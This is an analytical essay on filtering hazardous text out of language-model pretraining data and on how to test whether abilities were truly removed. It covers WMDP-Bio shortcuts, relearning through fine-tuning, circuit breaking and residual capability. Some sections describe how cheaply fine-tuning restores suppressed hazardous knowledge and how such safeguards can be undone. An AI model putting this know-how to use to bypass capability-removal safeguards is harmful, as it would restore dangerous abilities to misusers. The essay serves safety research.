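By August 2025, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful text out of pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of them explained precisely what they removed, how they did it, how much they removed, or how they checked that it worked. EleutherAI suggests competition between companies and the risk of copyright lawsuits as reasons.

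Reflection released its first open model, Beam, in November 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicates, sexual content and personal data, but does not give the share of text they removed. Reflection has put off filtering for individual harms until future models.

Without these details, outsiders cannot learn much about the training data from a released model's failure on a test of hazardous knowledge. The developer may have filtered the relevant text, the corpus may never have contained much of it, or later training may have taught the model to withhold the answer. Chen and colleagues' report is more useful because it compares a filtered and an unfiltered model, but it describes an experiment, not the training data of a particular product.

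### Breadth against precision

Filtered pretraining removes far more text than most removal tests:

| Experiment | What the researchers removed | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| *LoRIF*, smallest deletion | The 128 top-ranked passages for one test passage | 0.06% of passages |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,522 top-ranked examples for 50 facts | 0.7% of fine-tuning examples |
| Park and colleagues | 17,914 top-ranked examples for 50 facts | 1.1% of fine-tuning examples |
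| O'Brien and colleagues | Web documents with two or more blocklist terms | 8.42% of documents |
| Rathi and Radford, document filter | Web pages classified as medical | 18% of documents |

Park and colleagues deleted about 360 examples for each fact they tested, while O'Brien and colleagues deleted about 27,000 documents for each question on WMDP-Bio. Many of those documents bear on several questions or on none, but the difference helps explain why the broad filter removed so much of the ability.

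Filtering out a topic and pretraining from scratch addresses all three reasons why a retrained model might still know a fact. The filter removes many copies of the fact at once, including ones that an attribution method would rank low. Because training starts from scratch, the model has no earlier knowledge to draw on. The filter also covers a whole subject, so it removes many documents that make an answer more likely without stating it, such as a general introduction to virology.

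The drawback is that the result gives little information about which documents mattered. If a model loses an ability when trained without a class of 34.5 million documents, deleting the whole class was enough to remove it, but the ability may have depended on thirty million of the documents or on thirty thousand.

Restoring half of the deleted documents and training again would do little to narrow the class down, because the documents are redundant. As with the random halves of the data in the LDS, either half would almost always contain at least one document that teaches a given fact, so the ability would return whichever half the researchers restored.

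A better approach is to compare filters of different breadth. O'Brien and colleagues' four filtered models partly do this. For two of them, the researchers used the classifier to keep some of the flagged web documents. These models had about the same proxy scores as the two trained without any of the documents the blocklist flagged, so some of the 34.5 million deletions were probably unnecessary. The model trained with the 0.94% filter would be a much stronger test. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their main experiments but released it, so anyone can measure how much of the effect comes from the documents the classifier is most confident about.

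Precision matters less to a developer who only wants the ability gone. Rathi and Radford simulated a worse classifier by randomly flipping its labels, and found that even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Setting a poor classifier to remove more text partly made up for its errors. Larger models then learned the wanted subjects from the remaining text, although every filter that removed more text also made models somewhat worse at those subjects.

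Other researchers try to avoid this trade-off. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trains a model to store the unwanted knowledge in a chosen subset of its parameters and then erases them. When some labels were wrong, this removed more of the knowledge than filtering did. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrain on filtered data but also repeatedly train the model to do worse on the unwanted text. Both methods may be better at removing an ability, but neither identifies the documents it came from.

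O'Brien, Chen, Rathi and their colleagues all chose which text to remove by its topic. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that topic is a stand-in for whether text improves the unwanted ability. Some text on the topic may not improve it, and some text that does may pass the filter because it does not look relevant. In February 2026 they named filtering by attribution scores as a possible approach for future work.

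To test attribution on a hazardous ability, researchers could rank a pretraining corpus by influence on the proxy questions, delete the top 0.94% of documents, and train a model from scratch. They could then compare it with O'Brien and colleagues' existing model, trained without the 0.94% the classifier selected, and with a new model trained without a random 0.94%. Chang and colleagues have already scored a corpus about a third as large as O'Brien and colleagues' web data, for a model of similar size. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs took about five days on 128 GPUs, so the two new models would take about ten days on the same machines, plus the time to score the corpus.

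## Testing what the retrained model can still do

A removal test subtracts one test score from another, so its result is only as reliable as the test. If a model can score points without the ability being tested, it will keep those points whatever documents are deleted. A retrained model may also still have the ability but struggle with the test's format, and so appear to have lost it.

### Right answers without the question

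Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, probably because the test's writers had to make the right answers precise. An earlier paper, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), reported 42% for the same strategy and found that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. Gemma-2B, a small open model, chose "All of the above" even when it was the first option.

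The same researchers tested Gemma-2B with the four options in all 24 possible orders. It answered 172 questions correctly in every order, but it may not have known the answers to all of them. When the researchers deleted the question and left only the options, the model still chose correctly in every order for 39 of the 172, and in at least 20 of the 24 orders for 72.

Models can score below the 46% achieved by picking the longest answer. On the full test, O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model scored 39.9% and their weakly filtered model scored 41.2%. Models use such cues only some of the time, so researchers can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed number from every score.

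### Two repairs and two verdicts

O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions as guessable because three models all answered them correctly from the options alone. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% on the full test this way. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 179 questions, so they must have relied on many of the same cues. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the highest score, because that model's training data reportedly ended three months before the test came out.

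On the remaining 868 questions, the three scores work out to 34%, 29% and 27%, much closer to guessing. These scores make the repaired test look slightly better than it is, because the same three models determined which questions to drop, and another model might find cues that one of them missed. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, flags an item if only two of its three models succeed without the question, a rule that would have dropped more questions here.

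The other repair scores each answer separately. For each answer a, the researchers calculate:

score(a) = (1/|a|) · Σ log p(t)

The sum runs over the tokens t of the answer, p(t) is the probability the model assigns to t given the question and the preceding tokens, and |a| is the number of tokens. Without the division, short answers would have an advantage, because every extra token lowers the total. A three-token answer with a total of −6 scores −2, and a ten-token answer with a total of −12 scores −1.2, so the longer answer ranks higher.

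This version leaves out 197 questions that make sense only when all the options are shown, such as those asking which option is most effective. It keeps at least 208 of the 405 questions that the other repair drops, so the two versions differ in their questions as well as their format.

The table shows the share of the ability that each filter removed, calculated from O'Brien and colleagues' scores with a floor of 25%.

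| Version of the test | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions, multiple choice | 46% | 42% |
| 868 questions without known shortcuts, multiple choice | 42% | 50% |
| 1,076 questions, each answer scored separately | 105% | 84% |

Dropping the guessable questions changed these shares much less than scoring each answer separately did. Circuit breaking fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject. It did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice and slightly worse when each answer was scored separately.

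Separate scoring better measures whether a model knows a specific fact, but it may miss knowledge that the model could recognise but not produce. Neither version measures how well a model would explain the subject. For example, Rathi and Radford's document and token filters had similar effects on medical exam scores but very different effects on free-form answers.

The score a model should fall to after the removal is also uncertain. According to *SHRED* (2026), a substantial share of WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the papers that the test's makers published with it. For 92.9% of the biology questions, at least one long word from the right answer appears in those papers, but many of these matches are coincidences. Deleting only the papers therefore may not bring a model down to 25%, the score expected from guessing. This is less of a problem for O'Brien and colleagues' experiment,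 because they used a blocklist to search the whole corpus for the papers' vocabulary.

A model's score can even rise after it trains on false information. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the papers to contain false biology, then trained filtered models on the rewritten papers. They expected scores to fall, but scores often rose. They suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions.

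### Relearning as a test

A low score can mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it has it but doesn't show it. Researchers try to distinguish the two by fine-tuning the model on text about the subject. They fine-tune a reference model on the same text, test both at intervals, and compare how quickly their scores rise.

A model should need less training to relearn something it once learned, an effect called savings. *Lost but not erased* (2026) tested this in speech models, with experiments that imitate children who lose their first language after being adopted abroad. Models that had trained on German and then switched to another language reached 70% accuracy in German sooner than models that had never trained on it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers, so those layers probably held what remained of the German training.

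O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models, the unfiltered model and models with circuit breaking on the published papers used to write the test's questions. It is hard to think of more useful text for relearning. The longest runs took 10,000 steps and used 305 million tokens, equal to about 0.06% of the pretraining text. Models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small fraction of this training. Filtered models improved too, but were still below the unfiltered model at the end.

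They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject. The filtered models' scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

Rathi and Radford's medical experiment is a partial replication, with a smaller gap between filtering and unlearning. They measured how many tokens of medical text their 1.8-billion-parameter models had to train on to match the unfiltered model's loss. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's internal representations of a subject towards random ones. Models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as those treated with RMU. Token filtering raised this to 3 times as many when it only stopped the model from learning to predict medical tokens, and 13 times as many when it also hid those tokens from the model.

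The RMU model recovered fastest, even though its loss on medical text before relearning was much higher than that of any filtered model. The factor of 1.5 for document filtering is far below the more than tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues report. The experiments differ in model size, subject, unlearning method and measure, so it is unclear which of these explains the gap.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports a less encouraging result for models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from pretraining made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the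 lost performance, and it cost less than $80 in computing time even for the largest model. The study trained only one model for each size and filter, and its tests measured prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' longest runs would cost about $50. That run did not fully restore the filtered models' performance, so full recovery would cost more, though probably not enough to stop anyone. The obstacle may instead be obtaining the text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to put together, whereas most viral protein sequences are already public.

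The two replications also disagree about the effect of model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need a larger share. One likely reason is that Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount.

### What the speed of relearning proves

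Fast relearning suggests that a model kept the knowledge only if it is faster than learning from nothing, so the best reference is a model that never had the knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained such models from scratch without Korean text, or without multiplication and division. Models that had supposedly unlearned these subjects relearned them quickly. The paper then trained a new model, starting from random parameters, to imitate an unlearned one. The new model behaved the same way on tests but relearned much more slowly, which is good evidence that the unlearned model's parameters still held knowledge that its answers did not show.

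Results can depend on the data, as *UNO* (2025) found with image generators. Every unlearned model recovered the forgotten attribute faster than a model retrained without it on photographs of celebrities, but more slowly on handwritten digits.

An ability that returns after fine-tuning on unrelated text is stronger evidence of stored knowledge, because the model can't have learned it from that text. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), researchers erased a logical clause from small networks and then fine-tuned them on other clauses. The erased clause could return, and the weights tended to move back along the path they had taken during erasure. This fits what happened to circuit breaking when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia.

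Fast relearning alone is weaker evidence that a model had stored the answer. Suppose a model receives a number X, which is either +1 or −1, and the right answer is always X. The model outputs a·X and starts with a = 0, so it always outputs zero, which gives no information about the right answer. With the loss ½(a − 1)², the gradient at a = 0 is −1, so a single step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always right. It relearned in one step without having stored the answer, because it already had X in a usable form and needed to learn only one number.

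Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, use this example to argue that a model lacking some knowledge will not necessarily be slow to relearn it. They also tested O'Brien and colleagues' released models. They first rewrote the models' parameters in a way that changes how the models respond to training but leaves every answer unchanged, then fine-tuned them on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps. The figures are averages over three seeds.

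| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model closed the gap on the training questions, and rewriting the unfiltered model reversed the gap on the held-out questions. Neither rewrite changed what the models knew at the start, so relearning speed can't be a direct measure of missing knowledge.

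Rosati and colleagues go further and suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance to relearning, but their results don't establish this. The rewritten filtered model still scored six points lower than the unfiltered model on held-out questions. They also compared it with the unfiltered model as released, when a fair comparison would use the version of each model that relearns fastest. And they trained for 293 steps on test questions, which is very different from training for 10,000 steps on scientific papers. They accept that removing information can still be useful.

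Slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge is missing either. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on filtered data while also training it to do worse on medical text. Although this model had seen more medical text than one pretrained only on the filtered data, it needed more than 20 times as many tokens of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

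Some of the recovery that tests record may be a restored ability to guess well rather than restored knowledge. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines 28 questions from WMDP-Cyber, the computer security part of the same benchmark. Accuracy rose after relearning on 21 of them, and the right answer was the longest option in 11 of those 21, compared with one of the other seven. This is only a hint, because a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven.

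### Open-book questions

A model retrained on filtered data may still be able to use the removed facts when someone supplies them. In the Varnholt example, a model trained without any of the five supporting documents would not know where she was born. With the obituary in its prompt, it would probably answer "Halvenmoor", because it learned to read obituaries from other text.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, which a language model wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 of the published papers. Each question had to have one answer that experts would know, and it had to be hard for anyone else but trivial for a reader with the abstract. The models answered every question twice, once without the abstract (closed-book) and once with it in the prompt (open-book).

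In the closed-book version, the filtered models scored close to chance. In the open-book version, they scored slightly below the unfiltered model. So the filters had removed knowledge but left most of the skill of reading about biology. The small gap may exist because background knowledge helps a model understand an abstract.

By contrast, models with circuit breaking often failed even when the abstract contained the answer, because the method disrupts how they process the subject. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence of which facts they still store. Combining circuit breaking with filtering made models more resistant to several kinds of attack, but every model did well once O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned it and gave it the abstracts.

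The open-book test is easy by design. The prompt always contains the right passage and nothing misleading, and finding one fact in one abstract is mostly reading comprehension. A search tool would return many documents, some wrong or irrelevant, and a real task might require combining several. Success on the test shows that the filtered models can find an answer in a passage they are given, but not that they could carry out a project with the information.

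### Abilities beyond recall

O'Brien and colleagues say that WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge, and that dangerous abilities may also require interpreting images and using tools. Rathi and Radford similarly complain that some existing evaluations measure abilities that appear only in large models, and that the others mostly measure knowledge.

A model's score on separate questions doesn't reliably predict its success on a long task. Suppose a laboratory procedure has ten steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the procedure in about 60% of attempts, while one at 80% per step completes it in about 11%. A filter that takes 15 points off a quiz score could therefore remove most of the ability to finish the task. But if the filtered model can search for what it doesn't know and gets back to 94% per step, it completes the procedure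 in about 54% of attempts. A closed-book quiz would show almost none of that recovery.

This is one reason Kyle O'Brien, first author on *Deep Ignorance*, has become more cautious. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) wrote in autumn 2026 that the paper may have given "a too rosy picture" of filtering. In 2025, O'Brien had thought that models with search tools offered attackers little extra help, since people could run the same searches themselves. O'Brien now thinks this was a mistake, influenced by the chatbots of the time, because AI agents can greatly help even people who already have the relevant skills.

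Models might also infer missing knowledge from the remaining training data. A commenter on O'Brien's 2025 announcement of the paper argued that a model trained without any text about bombs could still work out how to build one from general physics and chemistry. The proxy questions mostly test recall of established facts, so they don't measure this ability. The models in the filtering experiments were probably too weak to do this, but much stronger ones might not be.

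Nobody has published a comparison of filtered and unfiltered models at the largest scale. Reflection's Beam has over 70 times as many parameters as O'Brien and colleagues' models and was trained on about 43 times as much text. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size in both Rathi and Radford's and Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few documents a filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says it filtered training data for a recent Kimi model to limit its hacking ability. The results come from Moonshot's private benchmarks, and someone replying to O'Brien's post called them weak.

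Longer tasks are also hard to test at small scale, because a model with 7 billion parameters may not be able to plan a ten-step experiment even when no documents are removed from its training data. Researchers would have to pretrain two much larger models or choose a harmless skill that small models can learn.

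## What remaining capability says about missed documents

A retrained model often keeps part of an ability after researchers delete every document on a list. Its remaining performance above the floor is called residual capability. The list may have missed some relevant documents, but that is only one of six possible explanations.

| Explanation | In the Varnholt example | Observation that points to it |
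|---|---|---|
| The list missed supporting documents | The town-history page that misspells her name is still in the training data | A different kind of search turns up documents that state the fact, and deleting them lowers the score more than deleting as many random documents |
| The model infers the answer from related text | Other pages mention that Varnholt went to school in Halvenmoor | The model gives the same kind of answer about people for whom it is wrong |
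| A general skill is enough to pass the test | The other three options are rivers | The model does equally well on questions about newly invented people |
| The knowledge came from outside the corpus that researchers searched | The model read the obituary in an earlier stage of training, or looks it up with a search tool | The ability disappears when training starts from random parameters and the model has no tools |
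| The test has a shortcut | "Halvenmoor" is the longest option | The model still picks it when researchers delete the question |
| Seed noise | One retrained model makes a lucky guess | The gap above the floor shrinks towards zero as researchers average more training runs |

A properly measured floor already includes the effects of shortcuts, general skill and most inference from related text, because a model never trained on the supporting documents would benefit from all three. Researchers who use the random-guessing score as the floor count these effects as remaining capability.

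### Telling the explanations apart

Checking for shortcuts requires no training, so it makes sense to do that first. Checking for seed noise takes a few more training runs. If a retrained model still correctly answers questions about five of 50 deleted facts, researchers can retrain with other seeds and see whether the new models get the same five right. Lucky answers will change from seed to seed, whereas missed documents will tend to produce the same ones.

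When a model infers answers from related text, the same answers also survive every time, so inference is harder to distinguish from missed documents. Exceptions help separate the two. If a model answers "Dutch" when asked for the native language of people who were born in Amsterdam but grew up speaking something else, it is probably guessing from the birthplace. If it answers correctly, it was probably trained on text about them.

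In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) give an example of a model learning something that its training data only implies. They inserted chat conversations into pretraining data, each under a made-up username and written to fit a short description of the speaker. Given a description and ten usernames, a model with 8 billion parameters picked the right username 34% of the time for conversations that appeared 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. Searching the corpus for the description would not have found these conversations.

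Another way to test whether related text remains is to delete more of it and see whether the score changes. *Beyond Data Filtering* did this with a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. When trained without the articles labelled as biology, the model predicted biology text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the computation. Also removing articles on medicine, chemistry and environment lowered that figure only to 4%. Most of the remaining ability was probably general skill at predicting English, although articles on other topics also contain some biology.

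### One hundred documents, ninety on the list

Even if missed documents are the only explanation for the remaining capability, the amount that remains does not measure what share of the relevant documents the list missed. Suppose that 100 documents state an invented fact that the model could not otherwise guess, and an attribution list contains 90 of them. Researchers delete those 90 and retrain, leaving ten in the training data.

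The result depends on how quickly the model learns from repetition. In the table, after training on n of the documents, a fast learner assigns the right answer a probability of n/(n + 3), and a slow learner assigns it a probability of n²/(n² + 1,600).

| Supporting documents on the list | Documents left | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
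| 90 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The list missed 10% of the documents, but the fast learner keeps 79% of its original probability and the slow learner keeps 7%. Reading the remaining probability as the share of documents missed would make the list look far worse than it is for the fast learner and slightly better than it is for the slow learner. For the fast learner, a list with half of the documents looks almost useless, and even a list with 99 of them leaves a quarter of the original probability.

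The same residual can also have different explanations, depending on how quickly the model learns. A probability of 0.06 suggests that about ten documents remain if the model learns slowly. A model that learns quickly would reach 0.25 from a single document, so 0.06 would have to come from something else, such as a partly informative related page.

Random subsets of the data, like those used in the LDS, rarely remove enough documents to change the fast learner much. A random half of the corpus usually keeps between 40 and 60 of the 100 documents, and in that range the model's probability stays between 0.93 and 0.95.

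### Measured learning curves

Experiments that control the number of copies have found both slow and fast learning. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into web text, for a total of 1 billion tokens. Each biography appeared between 1 and 256 times. A model with 42.5 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Most of the rise in recall came between about 10 and 100 appearances, so ten remaining documents would have taught this model little.

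Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model learned faster. They inserted biographies up to 256 times into 100 billion tokens of web text. After 16 copies, the model supplied a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt contained most of the biography, but accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. Missing the same ten documents could therefore look serious or harmless, depending on how the test questions are worded.

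*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Recall rose along an S-shaped curve with a combined measure of the model's size and how often the topic appears in training data. These two variables explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families. A larger model should therefore recover more from the same missed documents, so a list that passes a removal test on a small model may fail on a large one.

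For natural facts, the evidence is mostly correlational. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models are more likely to recall facts that appear more often in the training data, and that this correlation emerges early in pretraining. Kandpal and colleagues' figures for BLOOM imply that accuracy rises by about ten points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. If deleting documents lowers accuracy along the same curve, then deleting 9,000 out of 10,000 would lower it from 55% to about 45%. Deleting a list that contains 90% of the relevant documents would therefore leave more than 80% of the original accuracy. This is only an estimate, because the curve compares different questions and many of the documents counted as relevant don't answer them.

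### Some missed documents count for more than others

The number of missed documents would be a poor guide to remaining capability even if researchers knew the learning curve, because some copies teach a model much more than others. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, inserted invented facts into the pretraining data of bilingual models. On average, reading a fact in the other language helped a 360-million-parameter English–Arabic model only 0.9% as much as reading it in the language of the question, and a 7-billion-parameter model 5.9% as much. A list that missed a hundred Arabic copies of an English fact would have poor recall, but those copies might together help the smaller model answer in English about as much as one English copy.

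*Facts in Stats* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments that a model needs to see a fact in varied contexts, not just repeated in one template, in order to recall it. Wei and colleagues similarly found that when their larger model saw many copies, training on paraphrased biographies instead of exact duplicates made the details easier to recall from the name alone. The documents that a keyword search misses are likely to have unusual wording, so they may contribute more to recall than the near-duplicates it finds.

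Timing can matter even more. When Wei and colleagues inserted their texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not retained them. When they inserted them only in the last quarter, the model retained more than when the copies were spread throughout training. Ten missed documents could therefore leave a large residual if they were near the end of the data, but none if they were near the beginning.

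Researchers can get around some of this by converting the remaining capability into an equivalent amount of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* did so with models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the ability to remove. The researchers trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. They compared these losses with that of a model trained with their own method, which stores the unwanted knowledge in parameters that they later erase. That model had read 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens, so its remaining ability was equivalent to training on less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish.

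For a removal test on facts, researchers could insert invented facts at known frequencies and measure how the model's score changes with frequency in a single training run. If the score that remains after removal matches the score on invented facts that appear eight times, the missed text has about the same effect as eight copies. It might consist of eight documents, two very informative ones, or hundreds that only hint at the answer. The invented facts would add little to the training data. All of Wei and colleagues' insertions, including repeats, made up 0.08% of their smaller corpus.

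### Filters that let some text through

Filtering experiments test the same thing for whole subjects. In the experiment with Spanish stories, the loss on Spanish fell quickly once the filter missed even a few stories. A filter with 99% recall, meaning it removes 99% of the unwanted text, would leave about 7 million tokens of Spanish in that dataset, which is a lot of text for learning basic vocabulary and grammar.

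Rathi and Radford's experiment with deliberate errors shows a similar pattern for medicine. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They made it worse by flipping a random share r of its labels, which gives an error rate of:

1 − 0.89 · (1 − r) − 0.11 · r

Flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. When models with up to 521 million parameters were pretrained at each error rate, the first small increases in error did a lot of harm, and further increases did less and less. This is expected if models learn the most from the first medical text that gets through.

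Flipping labels also removes ordinary text, so this test does not measure the effect of recall alone. But removing ordinary text should not make a model better at medicine, so filtering probably became less effective because of the medical tokens that got through.

Rathi and Radford also compared classifiers of different quality, setting each one to remove exactly 20% of tokens. Better classifiers generally gave a better trade-off between losing medical knowledge and keeping the rest. A removal test can compare two ranked lists of documents in the same way, by removing the same amount of data for each. Remaining capability can therefore help to compare the lists even when it can't show how complete either one is.

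A model can keep an ability even after a lot of related text is removed from its training data. Glarou and Jaggi removed the documents most related to medicine from a web corpus, up to 20% of its tokens. Their 1-billion-parameter model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions rose by 1.27. When they also periodically trained the model to do worse on some of the removed documents, the loss rose by 4.09, so the filtered model still had medical ability to lose. The 4.09 rise may overstate how much ability remained, since training a model to do badly can push its loss above that of a model that has never read about medicine.

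It is unclear whether the number of missed documents or their share of the corpus matters more. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites research on data poisoning in which the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. If the same holds for missed documents, a filter with 99% recall becomes less adequate as the corpus grows, because the 1% it misses amounts to more documents. Wei and colleagues found that a model learned less from the same number of copies when they were diluted in five times as much text. The two results may be compatible, because Wei and colleagues kept the model's size fixed in that comparison and also found that larger models learn from fewer copies. The effects of a larger model and a larger corpus could therefore largely cancel out when both grow together.

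### A second pass on the retrained model

If the list may be incomplete, researchers can run the attribution method again on the retrained model:

1. Retrain without the listed documents, using several seeds, and keep only the questions that most of the retrained models still answer correctly.
2. Split those questions into one set for ranking and one for measuring.
3. Score the remaining documents using the retrained models, and average the scores.
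4. Read the new top-ranked documents and sort them into those that state the fact, those that only make the answer likelier, and those with no visible connection to it.
5. Delete the ones that state the fact, along with an equal number of random documents for the control, and retrain again.
6. Stop when the score reaches the floor, when the new list contains no more supporting documents, or when deleting them lowers the score no more than the control does.

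This procedure is an inference from how attribution methods work, not a published experiment. Ilyas and colleagues came close when they searched for the smallest set of images whose removal flips a prediction, as did Yu and colleagues when they tested removals of increasing size. Both groups deleted progressively further down a ranking, but they calculated that ranking only once.

Recalculating the scores should help because the documents are redundant. For the fast learner in the example, deleting one document out of 100 lowers the probability by about 0.0003, while deleting one of the last ten lowers it by 0.019, 67 times as much. The effects of the remaining documents should therefore be easier to distinguish from noise. Saturation would also decrease, because the factor 1 − p in the cross-entropy gradient rises from 0.03 to 0.23 when p falls from 0.97 to 0.77.

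A second pass with the same method is unlikely to find documents that the method misses systematically. If an influence method gives low scores to long pages that mention a fact only briefly, it will probably do so again. Using a different method for the second pass, such as BM25 after an influence method, partly addresses this.

Comparing two different searches also gives an estimate of how many documents both missed, using a technique ecologists use to count animals. Suppose BM25 finds 80 documents that state the fact, an influence method finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. BM25 found 40 of the influence method's 50, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the documents that state the fact, there are about 80/0.8 = 100 in total. The two searches together found 90, so about ten are missing. This estimate is too low if some documents are hard for both methods to find, which is likely. But it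 does estimate the number of missed documents, which residual capability does not.

The main drawback of repeated passes is the compute they require. Three passes, each with a random-removal control and three seeds per condition, take 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 training runs. At the scale of O'Brien and colleagues' models, that would take about 90 days on 128 GPUs. Repeated passes are more realistic for fine-tuning data or small pretrained models.

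Each pass deletes more text, so researchers can also go too far. Once the new lists no longer contain documents that state the fact, further passes delete text that only helps the model guess it.

### When the ability disappears

Conversely, a list of documents can be incomplete even if removing them eliminates the ability. In Yu and colleagues' tests on FTRACE, the lists whose deletion lowered accuracy most contained only about a quarter of the labelled examples.

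A large drop may come from broad damage to the model. The random-removal control and tests of unrelated abilities can reveal such damage, but a targeted deletion may also do more general harm than a random one. *Beyond Data Filtering* shows another way to check. Its method left the model slightly worse at general text than filtering did, which could have explained why the model relearned biology slowly. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that were about equally weak at general text. Their own model still resisted relearning about as well as the one trained without biology articles. A removal test could similarly compare the retrained model with an earlier checkpoint of the original model that has the same general loss. If this checkpoint still has the ability, general weakness is unlikely to explain why the retrained model lost it.

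Models with similar general loss can also differ in how well they learn rare facts. Lu and Zhang compared 16-bit training with a simulation of NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format for faster training. Loss on web text differed by only about 2%, but the 4-bit model needed 1.52 times as many appearances of a fact to reach the same recall. If researchers trained the original model in 16 bits and retrained it in 4 bits to save time, ten remaining documents would have only about the effect of seven. A list that missed those ten documents could then pass the test because of the number format.

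A weak test can also make an ability seem to disappear. When Wei and colleagues gave their models a username and asked which of ten descriptions fitted the speaker, accuracy was close to guessing. The models achieved the 34% score only when the question was reversed and asked for the username. A researcher who had asked only the first question would have thought that the models had learned nothing about the speakers. Wei and colleagues conclude that any such test gives only a lower bound on what a model has memorised.

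Finally, the list may have missed some documents, but too few for this particular model to learn from. The slow learner scores only 0.06 after the deletion, which looks like success, but ten supporting documents remain. A larger model trained on the same data might learn the fact from them, and that possibility matters more than the test score to a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability.

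### How strong the inference is

Remaining capability is the best evidence of an incomplete list when the model can't guess the facts being tested. Gaber and colleagues' models scored around chance on invented facts that they had never read. If researchers delete the listed documents and retrain from scratch, and the model still scores well above chance on such facts with every seed, then some text that teaches them must remain in the data. The test can be sensitive to a single document, since Wei and colleagues' models answered some benchmark questions better after those questions had appeared in the training data just once. The retrained model's answers could reveal a single paraphrased copy that a keyword search missed.

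Remaining capability may not mean that documents were missed, because models often keep some capability even when the list of removed documents is complete. On FTRACE, Yu and colleagues' models kept about 77% accuracy without any of the labelled examples, probably because of pretraining and related text.

How strongly a residual suggests that the list missed documents therefore depends on how often a complete list would also leave a residual. Suppose researchers consider a list equally likely to be complete or incomplete, and an incomplete list leaves a residual 80% of the time. With invented facts and training from scratch, a complete list might leave a residual only 5% of the time, through noise. Finding a residual then raises the probability that the list is incomplete from 50% to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05), or 94%. With ordinary facts and a pretrained model, a complete list might leave a residual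 60% of the time, and finding one raises the probability only to 57%.

What the remaining ability shows also depends on what the list was supposed to contain. If its maker claimed that the documents were necessary for the ability, any ability that remains above chance counts against the claim, whether it comes from a missed copy or from a page about Varnholt's school. If the claim was only that the list contains every document that states the fact, ability that comes from the school page is not evidence about whether the list is complete.
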